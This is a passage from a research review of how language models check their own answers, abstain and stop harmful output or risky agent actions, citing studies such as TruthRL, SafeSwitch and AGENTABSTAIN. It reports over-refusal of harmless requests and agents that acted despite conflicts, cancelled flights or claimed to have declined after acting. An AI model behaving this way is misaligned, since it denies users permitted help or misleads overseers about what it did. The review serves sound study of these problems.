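A study of revision also suggests that models' preference for their own text is not the main cause. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, used tasks with rules that a program can check, such as writing only in capital letters. They showed models a draft that broke a rule and an edit that a program had confirmed as a fix. Models rejected 15.3% of fixes to their own drafts, while other models rejected 20.4% of fixes to the same drafts, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only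 85 drafts, the study could have missed a moderate effect, and it tested mid-tier models on rules that are easy to check. But it should have shown some sign of any strong resistance to correction.

Repeating the check did not help either. Jin and colleagues gave each verdict and its explanation back to the model for five rounds of revision. Depending on the question set, the model ended up accepting a wrong answer to 67% to 96% of the questions it had first answered wrongly, and it corrected only 1.5% to 5.9%. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

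### Replacing the verdict with a visual test

Jin and colleagues' repair, MirageCheck, uses the same model to test a specific difference between two answers. It applies only to answers that the ordinary check has accepted:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing the first answer. If the first answer was fluid in the left lung, the second might be fluid in the right. The model turns this disagreement into a neutral instruction, such as to report which side the fluid is on.
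2. In a fresh context, the model sees only the image and this instruction, and records what it observes.
3. The model then receives the recorded observation and the two answers in random order, without the image, and chooses the answer that the observation supports. The system keeps its acceptance only if this is the original answer.

The second answer only determines what the model should look for, so it does not count as another vote. The table shows averages over the five question sets. The shares of right answers accepted follow from the paper's figures for false acceptance and balanced accuracy (the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected).

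| Check | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84% | 73% | 55.5% |
| MirageCheck | 62% | 40% | 61.2% |

MirageCheck doubled the gap between the two acceptance rates, from 11 to 22 percentage points, but much of the fall in false acceptance came from rejecting more answers overall, including correct ones. Its balanced accuracy was 61%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. On MedXpert-QA, a set of expert-level questions, MirageCheck scored 51.8%, no better than the ordinary check, so it apparently cannot make up for missing medical knowledge. In the five-round loop, it prevented the decline, keeping average accuracy at 41.3%, but corrected very little.

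The problem is probably less severe for everyday images. In a smaller comparison of five models, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general image questions than on medical ones. Jin and colleagues do not attribute the difference to medicine itself, because the question sets may differ in other ways, such as difficulty. Larger models may also perceive medical images better. Gemma also had a high rate of false acceptance on trivia, so the problem is not confined to images, but there is no direct equivalent of a visual test for a forgotten fact.

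### Checks by another model

If a model tends to repeat its own mistakes, a different model should be a better checker. Lu and colleagues tested this with 37 models from seven families on nine sets of problems. Models in the same family, such as the Qwen3 models of different sizes, share a developer and a design. The researchers counted base models, which have had no further training after learning to predict text, as separate families.

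They measured a checker by how much it would improve a system that keeps sampling answers until the checker accepts one. If the solver is right with probability a, and the checker accepts a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, then

gain = at / (at + (1 − a)f) − a

The gain from checking is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the solver's original accuracy. The gain is zero when the checker accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, even if most of its verdicts are correct. For example, a checker that accepts every answer from a solver with 90% accuracy gives the correct verdict 90% of the time but improves nothing. For Gemma's trivia answers, the gain would be about 6 percentage points.

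Lu and colleagues found that checks by a model from another family produced the largest gains on average, and self-checks the smallest. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. In general, the more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's errors. The researchers measured similarity with a separate model that turns each solution into a list of numbers.

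They suggest that Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gain little from checking themselves because they have already checked their work while solving the problem. High accuracy may be a simpler part of the explanation, because the gain can never exceed the solver's error rate, 1 − a. A solver that is right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points. In the comparison across families, strong models also checked the work of many weaker solvers, which make more errors and often more obvious ones. Developers with access to a stronger model should therefore also test whether having it answer the question directly works better than having it check a weaker model's answer.

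### Training a model to check itself

Training may also make a model better at checking its own answers. Chen and colleagues compared two ways of training Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a reward more likely. One version of each model was rewarded for solving maths problems correctly, and the other only for judging correctly whether its own solutions were right. Half of the solutions in the second version's training data were right and half were wrong, so approving every solution would have earned the reward only half the time.

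The table shows average accuracy on six sets of maths problems and the average number of tokens per solution. The last two columns show how often each version correctly judged solutions written by another model.

| Model | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to check | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to check | Verdicts, trained to solve | Verdicts, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
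| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models trained only to check answers solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, and their solutions were much shorter. Chen and colleagues think the trained checkers detect likely errors as they write, so they spend less text on unproductive checks. When Chen and colleagues gave models partly written solutions with planted errors, the version trained to check recovered more often.

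Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not make a model better at checking. This clearly holds for the two smaller models. Training the 3B model to solve problems lowered its checking accuracy from 59.8% to 55.2%. But the 7B model's checking accuracy rose almost as much from learning to solve (from 64.5% to 68.8%) as from learning to check (to 69.5%), so the gap between the two kinds of training might disappear in larger models.

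Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the 1.5B and 7B models their best averages, 22.7% and 40.3%. All these results come from small models working on mathematics, where a program can compare each final answer with a known solution. The models needed a great deal of outside feedback during training to be able to check their work without it.

### Whether checking is easier than solving

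People often argue for self-correction on the grounds that checking an answer is easier than finding one. This is clearly true when the answer can be tested without repeating the original work. Solving x³ − 2x = 21 takes some thought, but x = 3 is easy to confirm by substitution, since 27 − 6 = 21. Filling in a Sudoku may require a long search, but checking it takes only one look at each row, column and box. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped more on Sudoku, a similar kind of logic puzzle and mathematics than on questions that depend on knowledge.

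There is a faster way to check a matrix product than computing it again, although Lu and colleagues say there is no shortcut. To test whether AB = C, a checker can multiply both sides by a random vector v and compare A(Bv) with Cv. For large matrices this takes far fewer multiplications than recomputing AB, and a few repetitions make it very unlikely that an error goes unnoticed. A model benefits only if it uses this test instead of recomputing the product.

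Running a program gives the model information it did not generate, such as an error message or a wrong output. Writing a formal proof in a language such as Lean provides a stricter check, because a computer verifies that every step follows from the previous ones and rejects a persuasive but invalid argument. However, a program can pass its tests and still fail on an input they left out, and a valid formal proof may prove a different statement from the one the user had in mind.

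Proofs written in ordinary language are much harder to check. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Human experts spent more than 500 hours checking the 1,860 steps and judged 58% correct. They counted a step as wrong if it lacked sufficient justification or relied on an earlier mistake.

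Weak checkers approved almost every step. Judging by the published scores, GPT-4.1 accepted about 86% of the wrong steps and Llama 3.3 70B about 90%, while both accepted about 98% of the right ones. GPT-5 did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5%. gpt-oss-20b checked steps much better when it reasoned at length than when it reasoned briefly, and a vote among up to 16 brief checks did not make up the difference.

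The three models also judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly, which Pandit and colleagues take as a sign that checking is easier. But the comparison favours checking, because guessing at random gets half the verdicts right and almost never produces a correct proof step. And since every step that relies on a mistake also counts as wrong, finding one error can be enough to judge several later steps correctly.

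Checking helps least when it requires the same knowledge or perception as answering. A model that does not know which enzyme a drug inhibits usually cannot tell whether a proposed enzyme is correct. This is why Lu and colleagues found small gains on knowledge questions, and Jin and colleagues found the same problem with medical images.

Recall can be easier in one direction than the other. To list politicians born in New York, a model has to search through many names, but to answer "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" it needs only one well-known fact. Chain-of-Verification uses this difference to remove wrong names from the list. This would not work for a question such as "Who directed this film?" if the only available check were to ask it again.

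## Declining to answer

A model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question often cannot check its answer either, but it can still decline. This differs from safety refusal, where a model declines because an answer could do harm. A program can decide after the model answers, by comparing the model's confidence in the answer with a threshold. Developers can also train the model to write "I don't know" itself. In both cases, how often the system should decline depends on how serious a mistake would be.

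### When guessing pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and an abstention scores 0. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − k(1 − p)

This is above zero when p(1 + k) > k, so the system should answer only when

p > k / (1 + k)

If wrong answers lose no points (k = 0), the threshold is zero and the system should always answer, since even a 1% chance of a point is better than none. The threshold is 50% for k = 1, 75% for k = 3 and 90% for k = 9. This is Terven and colleagues' rule, rescaled with k = τ/(1 − τ).

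Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found that the vast majority of popular evaluations set k to zero, giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. They show that abstaining is never the best response under this grading, whatever the model believes about the answer, and they argue that the grading reinforces guessing. Suppose two models both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first declines the other 40, while the second guesses and gets 4 right. The second scores 64 to the first's 60, although it has made 36 false statements.

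Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, made the same argument when it launched AA-Omniscience, a test that deducts points for wrong answers. It also pointed out that attempts that may fail are useful in some work, such as writing new software features. A failed attempt at code does little harm if a test will reveal the failure, so k should be lower for such work than for a question about a drug dose.

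### Withholding a finished answer

A confidence threshold applied after the model answers is easy to adjust, so the same model can serve a quiz app with a low threshold and a pharmacy with a high one. But wrong answers can still pass the threshold if the model gives them consistently.

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested a gate that blocks an answer if the average of three scores is below 0.45. The scores are the agreement among three answers, the similarity between answers to two wordings of the question, and the share of the answer's words that appear in the supplied text. In ten of the test questions, two supplied sources contradicted each other, and the correct response was to abstain. GPT-4o usually picked one source and consistently repeated its claim, so the gate let seven wrong responses through.

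Instructing GPT-4o to abstain when the evidence was insufficient stopped all seven, but it also made the model decline one of the ten questions it could have answered. The gate and the instruction together gave the correct response to 98% of the 50 questions. However, the correct response to 40 of the 50 was to abstain, so a system that declined everything would have scored 80%.

### Teaching a model to decline

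R-Tuning, a method from 2024, trains a model to state whether it is sure of its answers. The developer first has the model answer the training questions and grades its answers. Each training example then gives the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. After training, the developer treats an "unsure" response as an abstention. The labels describe what the model knew before this training, so they can become outdated as it learns.

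*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The model writes several responses to each question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. For example, a group of five might contain one right answer, two abstentions and two wrong answers. The table compares TruthRL's reward with a binary one that treats abstentions as wrong.

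| Response | TruthRL reward | Compared with average | Binary reward | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +1 | +1.2 | +1 | +1.6 |
| Abstention | 0 | +0.2 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.8 | −1 | −0.4 |

The binary reward discourages abstentions and wrong answers equally. TruthRL's reward slightly encourages abstaining on this question, because the model usually gets it wrong when it answers. If the group had contained four right answers and one abstention, the abstention's reward would have been 0.8 below the group's average, and training would have discouraged abstaining.

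*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives an abstention the same reward as a right answer. After this training, Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure people, places and works. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. For every 1,000 questions, it gave about 180 right answers and 268 wrong ones. Before the training, the model rarely abstained, so it gave somewhat more right answers and far more wrong ones.

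An abstention always earns the full reward, so a model that maximised this reward would answer only when certain. Qwen3-8B still answered 45% of the PopQA questions and got most of those wrong, so the reward alone evidently does not determine how often a trained model abstains.

### A comparison at equal coverage

The usual scores cannot show whether a trained model or an outside threshold is better at deciding when to abstain. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives fewer wrong answers (0.05% of all questions, compared with 8%) but also fewer right ones (about 5%, compared with 72%). The second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

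In October 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches at the same coverage in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, without search, on questions from Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. For each model and dataset, they counted how many questions a TruthRL model answered, then set a threshold so that the original model, before TruthRL training, answered the same number.

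At equal coverage, a method can have fewer errors for only two reasons. It can answer more questions correctly, or it can be better at choosing which answers to withhold. Zhang, Wang and colleagues separate the two with the equation

r(c) = r₀/c − A − ((1 − c)/c) × D

Here c is coverage, r(c) is the risk at that coverage, and r₀ is the share of questions the original model gets wrong when it answers everything. A is the net number of wrong answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. D is the share of abstentions that fall on questions the original model got wrong.

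For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, c was 72.7%, and the published figures imply that r₀ was about 39.8%. The table shows what these rates mean for 1,000 questions, of which each method answers 727. The threshold uses semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning.

| | TruthRL | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers from the original model | 398 | 398 |
| Net wrong answers corrected | 45 | 0 |
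| Wrong answers withheld | 235 | 237 |
| Wrong answers given | 118 | 161 |
| Risk | 16.2% | 22.1% |

TruthRL had the lower risk, but it was no better at choosing what to withhold. Its whole advantage came from the 45 corrected answers.

The averages across all nine combinations show the same pattern. With TruthRL, 84.3% of abstentions were on questions that the original model had answered wrongly, compared with 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy, 74.8% for P(True) and 59.5% for average log-probability. TruthRL's net corrections averaged 5.1% of the questions answered and were positive in every combination. So abstention training mainly improved the answers, and a good outside signal such as semantic entropy was equally effective at choosing which ones to withhold.

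The figure for log-probability is worse than it looks, because the published results imply that withholding answers at random would have given about 55%. The signal may have been so weak because the models wrote out their reasoning first and the score covered only the tokens of the final answer. Once a model has named an answer in its reasoning, it will probably assign those tokens a high probability, whether or not the answer is right.

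The measure D is also limited because a model that abstains gives no answer to mark, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues judged each abstention by the original model's answer. If TruthRL training taught the model an answer but the model still abstained, the abstention counts as good.

### Training for accuracy and adding a threshold

If abstention training helps mainly by improving the answers, a developer could train the model only to answer well and leave abstention to an outside threshold. Zhang, Wang and colleagues call this method TAPS, for Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select. It has two stages:

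1. Reinforcement learning rewards the model with +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else.
2. A program scores each finished answer and withholds those with scores below a threshold. The score can come from semantic entropy or from a probe trained on the new model's hidden states.

TAPS was compared with R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO, a 2026 method that adjusts the value of abstaining during training. All the methods started from the same models and used the same training questions. The table gives the average risk over the nine combinations of model and question set, with each row calculated at the coverage of the method in the first column. Both thresholds use a probe.

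| Abstention training | Its risk | Threshold on the original model | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward +0.5 | 28.1% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward 0 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward −0.5 | 27.3% | 31.2% | 25.9% |

On average, TAPS's risk was 9.4 percentage points lower than UCPO's, 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's and 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's. UCPO and R-Tuning are weak baselines, because a threshold on the original model also beat them.

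TAPS's advantage over TruthRL is much less certain. TAPS had lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, but it led by only 0.9 points when TruthRL used its standard reward of 0 for abstaining. TAPS's average advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model, where its risk was 5.1 points lower. On the other two models, its risk was 0.3 points higher on average. The evidence therefore suggests that the two methods have roughly equal risk, but TAPS also lets an operator change its coverage without retraining.

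TruthRL's coverage is harder to change. An operator can add a threshold to make a TruthRL model answer less often, and on Qwen3-8B this sometimes gave a lower risk than TAPS at low coverage. But a threshold cannot make the model answer more often, because the model produced no answers to the questions it declined.

Accuracy training can also damage the signals that the threshold depends on. It raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every combination, but log-probability, P(True) and semantic entropy often became much worse at ranking Llama's answers. The probe held up better, probably because the researchers retrained it on the new model. Developers who update a model should therefore retrain the probe too, which requires a new set of marked answers.

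Grading errors are unlikely to explain these results. A separate model, gpt-oss-20b, graded the test answers and agreed with human graders on 91% of a sample of 300. In 25 of the 27 disagreements, it failed to credit a right answer.

The experiments cover only short factual questions and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Zhang, Wang and colleagues have not yet tested larger models, answers based on retrieved documents or tasks with many steps. They also trained each model separately for each question set and tested it on similar questions. Kadavath and colleagues found that a probe can do much worse on unfamiliar kinds of question, so TAPS may lose some of its advantage in general use.

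### Does the reward set the threshold?

If grading causes models to guess, changing the reward should change how often they guess. With a reward of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and r for an abstention, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when 2p − 1 > r, where p is the probability that the answer is right. The ideal confidence threshold for answering is therefore (1 + r)/2.

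Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained separate versions of Qwen2.5-7B with r, the reward for abstaining, set between −1 and 0. At −1, abstaining was penalized as much as a wrong answer, and the model answered nearly every question, as Kalai and colleagues would predict. At −0.9, the share of questions it answered dropped abruptly, although it should have declined only when its answer had less than a 5% chance of being right. Raising r further made little consistent difference.

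The table shows coverage for three of the nine combinations in their main experiment.

| Abstention reward | Ideal threshold | Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 51.7% | 79.1% | 38.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50.6% | 78.1% | 43.4% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 47.0% | 76.7% | 45.5% |

In eight of the nine combinations, coverage varied by less than 5 points. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, the model answered more questions when abstaining earned more, which is the wrong direction. Coverage could stay the same if the models were always either almost certain or almost clueless, but at least one model made too many errors for that to be the explanation. With a reward of +0.5 for abstaining, Qwen2.5-7B should have answered only when it had at least a 75% chance of being right, but it got only 62% of its answers on Natural Questions right.

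Che and colleagues, in a 2026 study that Zhang, Wang and colleagues cite, trace this problem to the training process. Part of their explanation is that the reward can stop providing a learning signal. When every sampled response to a question is an abstention, they all earn the same reward, so training has no better response to reinforce and the model keeps abstaining.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite result. Across several models and question sets, changing the reward for abstaining effectively controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. The two studies used different tasks and training, so developers cannot assume that either result will carry over. Developers should therefore measure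 the coverage of each version they train.

TAPS suggests another reply to Kalai and colleagues. Its first stage uses the kind of reward they criticise, in which an abstention earns no more than a wrong answer, but the finished system has a low risk because the threshold removes many of the guesses. Grading that rewards guessing therefore doesn't have to produce a system that guesses, although anyone who uses the model without the threshold still gets the guesses.

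### Questions that have no answer

Every question in the October comparison had a correct answer, even if the models did not know it, but many questions that people ask have none. For example, "When did Australia move its capital from Canberra to Sydney?" has a false premise, and "How tall is the tower?" does not specify the tower. A model's repeated answers to such questions may still agree with each other, so a confidence threshold may not filter those answers out.

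*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises or outdated information. Larger models were little better at abstaining. Additional training for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning models train on most directly.

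Grading may be part of the reason, because reasoning training commonly uses problems that all have answers and rewards correct final answers, so a model would rarely learn that declining can be right. A long reasoning trace also lets the model invent information the question left out. If a problem doesn't state a train's speed, the model can assume one and then calculate carefully from it.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found internal signs that reasoning models could tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones, although they often failed to abstain. The ten open models in which Nguyen and colleagues found the commit-abstain circuit showed the same gap between detecting an unsolvable problem and abstaining.

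Within each family of those ten models, the larger model generally separated answerable from unanswerable questions better. The AUROC ranged from 0.640 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.913 for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, each on one set of questions. This does not contradict AbstentionBench, which measured whether models actually abstained, because a larger model may separate the two kinds of question better and still answer too many that it should decline. AbstentionBench tested models released by mid-2025, so its 24% figure may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

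### How often leading models guess

AA-Omniscience, the test from Artificial Analysis, measures how often current models guess on factual questions in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator excludes questions the model got right. In November 2026, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). If a model gets 65 of 100 questions right and has a rate of 59%, it answers about 21 of the other 35 incorrectly, so about 24% of the answers it gives are wrong, not 59%.

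Google's Gemini 4 models guessed far less. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, gives rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, compared with 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. These rates are not directly comparable with those from the original version of the test, because Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy. On the original version, the earlier Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88%, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro*, and Argon had a rate of 15%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Argon's accuracy on that version was 50%, 5 points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's and 13 points lower than GPT-6 Astra's.

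A low rate alone does not show good judgement, because a model that declines every question has a rate of 0%. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%, in an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis. The rate also doesn't measure how many of the declined questions the model would have answered correctly.

The test's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is the scoring rule with k = 1, under which a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. The table applies a harsher penalty, k = 9, to the same answers. The numbers of wrong answers are calculated from the published rates, and the accuracy of Opus 5.5 from its rate and net score.

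| Model | Hallucination rate | Right, of 100 | Wrong, of 100 | Net score (k = 1) | Score with k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | about 2 | 46 | about 29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | about 5 | 54 | about 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65 | about 17 | 48 | about −91 |

Opus 5.5 narrowly beats Argon when a wrong answer subtracts as much from the score as a right one adds, although Opus 5.5's hallucination rate is more than ten times as high. Argon is clearly better if wrong answers are very harmful. For a user who can tolerate some errors, Carbon's ten extra right answers are probably worth its two or three extra wrong ones.

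Even the net score cannot show which model is better at recognising what it doesn't know. Argon answers about half of the questions and gets about 4% of those wrong, while Opus 5.5 answers more than 80% and gets about a fifth wrong. Opus 5.5 might do as well as Argon if it answered only the half it was most confident about. Testing this would require a confidence score for each of its answers and a threshold that lowered its coverage to Argon's.

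## Stopping harmful text or a risky action partway

A confidence threshold can hold back low-confidence answers, but a harmful answer can also have high confidence. If someone asks how to forge a prescription, a model may give the same correct answer in every sample, and being correct makes the answer more harmful. Stopping such answers requires a signal that estimates harm instead of uncertainty. The control loop is otherwise the same, and its action is usually a safety refusal.

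A harm signal can miss a harmful request or block a harmless one. The second error, over-refusal, is common with requests that only sound dangerous, such as "How do I kill a process on my laptop?"

### Discarding an unsafe draft

In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to abandon an unsafe response after starting it, whereas most safety training tries to make unsafe responses less likely. The researchers added a reset token to the model's vocabulary. When the model writes this token, the program shows the user only the text that follows it. The abandoned draft stays in the model's context, where it may help the model write a safer response.

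The training has two stages:

1. The model sees a request and the opening of an unsafe response, and learns to continue with the reset token and a safe response. A separate classifier first confirms that the opening is already unsafe. The model does not learn to write the opening itself.
2. The model learns from pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. In some pairs, the preferred response starts badly, resets and ends safely, while the rejected one stays unsafe. In others, the preferred response is safe throughout, while the rejected one resets needlessly and ends up unsafe.

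The table compares this with ordinary training on the same data. It shows unsafe responses as a share of 1,033 test prompts and helpfulness as a score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of general conversations.

| Model | Unsafe, ordinary | Unsafe, with reset | Helpfulness, ordinary | Helpfulness, with reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.8% | 6.1% | 5.20 | 4.96 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.2% | 1.5% | 6.68 | 7.12 |

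Llama reset on 49.9% of the test prompts, although only 5.2% of its responses were unsafe after ordinary training. Unless the new training made its first drafts much riskier, most of the drafts it deleted would have become safe responses. In one case, it deleted a refusal and wrote another refusal. Such needless resets may be partly due to the training pairs, none of which penalised replacing one safe response with another.

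On these prompts, resetting delayed the first useful token by about a second on average and cut output per second by 12%. Lowering the reset token's logit by 5 removed most of this slowdown and kept safety similar, while lowering it by 20 doubled the rate of unsafe responses. An operator can therefore use this adjustment like a threshold to set how readily the model resets.

The models almost never reset on ordinary requests, but Zhang and colleagues did not separately test harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the effect on over-refusal is unknown. Resetting also made the models more resistant to deliberate attacks, but the researchers did not consider any of the models adequately protected. They expect factual and reasoning errors to be harder to fix this way, because unsafe text is often easy to recognise once it is written.

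### Deleting only the unsafe passage

A full reset can discard pages of good code because of one offensive comment. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) proposed going back to any point in the text and replacing only the unsafe passage. An operator can adjust how readily the model does this for each safety policy.

Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) shortened the correction in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*. The model writes one token that names the type of violation and another that gives the number of tokens to delete. A program then deletes that many tokens from the output while the model continues writing. If the user sees the response as it is being written, the program has to hold back a small buffer, and the user would see part of any passage longer than the buffer before it was deleted.

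The researchers made training examples by inserting harmful passages into safe answers, so they knew exactly what the model should delete and how it should continue. Training on the earlier method's examples had lowered the quality of ordinary answers. A judge model rated those answers better than a standard model's only 28.2% of the time, compared with 49.4% after training on the new examples.

Reinforcement learning followed, with a second model as the critic:

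| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Safe throughout, nothing deleted | +1 |
| Unsafe passage deleted, good continuation | +1 |
| Unsafe passage deleted, poor or unsafe continuation | −0.2 |
| Safe passage deleted | −0.5 |
| Unsafe passage left in | −1 |

Let q be the probability that a passage is unsafe. Suppose the rest of the response is safe and the model always continues well. With these rewards, deleting the passage earns q − 0.5(1 − q) on average and keeping it earns (1 − q) − q, so deleting is better when q is above 3/7, or about 43%. If the model always continues badly, the threshold rises to about 65%.

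One test used responses that turned harmful partway through. Five ordinary Gemma and Llama models failed 68% to 81% of the time, compared with 3% to 7% for the fully trained versions. Models trained only on the constructed examples failed 3% to 6% of the time, so reinforcement learning added little in this test.

### Refusals triggered by hidden states

A probe can detect a likely harmful response before the model has written much of it. Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, call their version SafeSwitch. It treats a harmful response as the result of two events and trains a probe for each:

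p(harmful response) = p(harmful request) × p(model complies)

SafeSwitch uses two probes, one that reads the hidden state at the end of the request and one that reads it after the model has written three tokens. It multiplies their probabilities, and if the product exceeds 0.5, it adds weights to the output layer that make the model more likely to refuse and explain why. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the product is 0.72 and SafeSwitch intervenes. With 0.9 and 0.1, the product is 0.09 and SafeSwitch does nothing, because the low second probability means the model is already likely to refuse.

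The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. Lower is better in the first row and higher is better in the others.

| Test | Original | Safety prompt | SafeSwitch | Extra weights always on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 58.1% | 49.4% | 6.6% | 2.3% |
| Score on harmless requests that sound harmful | 73.5 | 63.5 | 62.5 | 36.5 |
| Quality of ordinary answers (AlpacaEval) | 32.6 | 29.9 | 30.6 | 17.2 |
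| TriviaQA | 68.1 | 67.7 | 68.1 | 66.9 |

The probes clearly help, because leaving the extra weights on all the time caused far more over-refusal and improved safety only slightly more. But the second row doesn't support Han and colleagues' description of the loss of usefulness as minimal. The score on harmless requests fell by 11 points for Llama and by 9 to 23.5 points across four models. Trivia questions don't measure this loss, because they rarely sound dangerous and so seldom trigger the probes. The false alarms included questions about historical events and about games or films involving crime.

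The 6.6% figure also depends on Han and colleagues having trained the extra weights on refusals to requests from SORRY-Bench itself, along with requests from a second safety test, TrustLLM. When they trained the weights on TrustLLM alone, Llama complied with 29.6% of the SORRY-Bench requests. That is still about half the original rate, and it better indicates how SafeSwitch would handle unfamiliar kinds of request.

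### Agents that should have stopped

Removing text from the screen does not undo a payment or restore a deleted file, so an agent has to stop before it takes a risky action. But an agent that stops too often is useless. Over-refusal tests such as XSTest and OR-Bench have shown that safety training can make models refuse harmless requests. A test of restraint therefore needs to measure both failures to stop and unnecessary stops.

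In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should complete one task in each pair, but a single change to the request, the tools or the environment makes it wrong to complete the other. For example, a user asks for a briefing based on the approved 2024 version of a document, but the official registry lists the 2025 version as the approved one. The agent should report the conflict instead of writing the briefing.

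An agent passes a pair only if it completes the first task and explicitly declines or asks for clarification in the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%.

| Model | Acted when it should | Stopped when it should | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
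| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

No model did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the three named models, multiplying the first two columns gives 59%, 60% and 40%, almost exactly the share of pairs passed, as one would expect if completing a task were unrelated to recognising when to stop. Within models, the correlation between the two abilities was slightly negative, averaging −0.10.

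The failures varied in seriousness. When agents should have stopped, they went ahead without objecting in 19.7% of runs. In another 17.8%, they withheld the action but did not tell the user anything was wrong, which the benchmark counts as a failure although it does no direct harm. In 2.6%, they acted and then claimed to have declined. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

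Some problems became visible only while the agent was working. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent went ahead after a tool had returned evidence of the problem. This resembles cases where a model needs a tool but doesn't call it, although evidence in the context doesn't prove that the model recognised the problem.

Agents were also no better at stopping correctly when their actions had consequences. They did so on 58.5% of tasks that involved changing something and 61.8% of tasks that were only requests for information.

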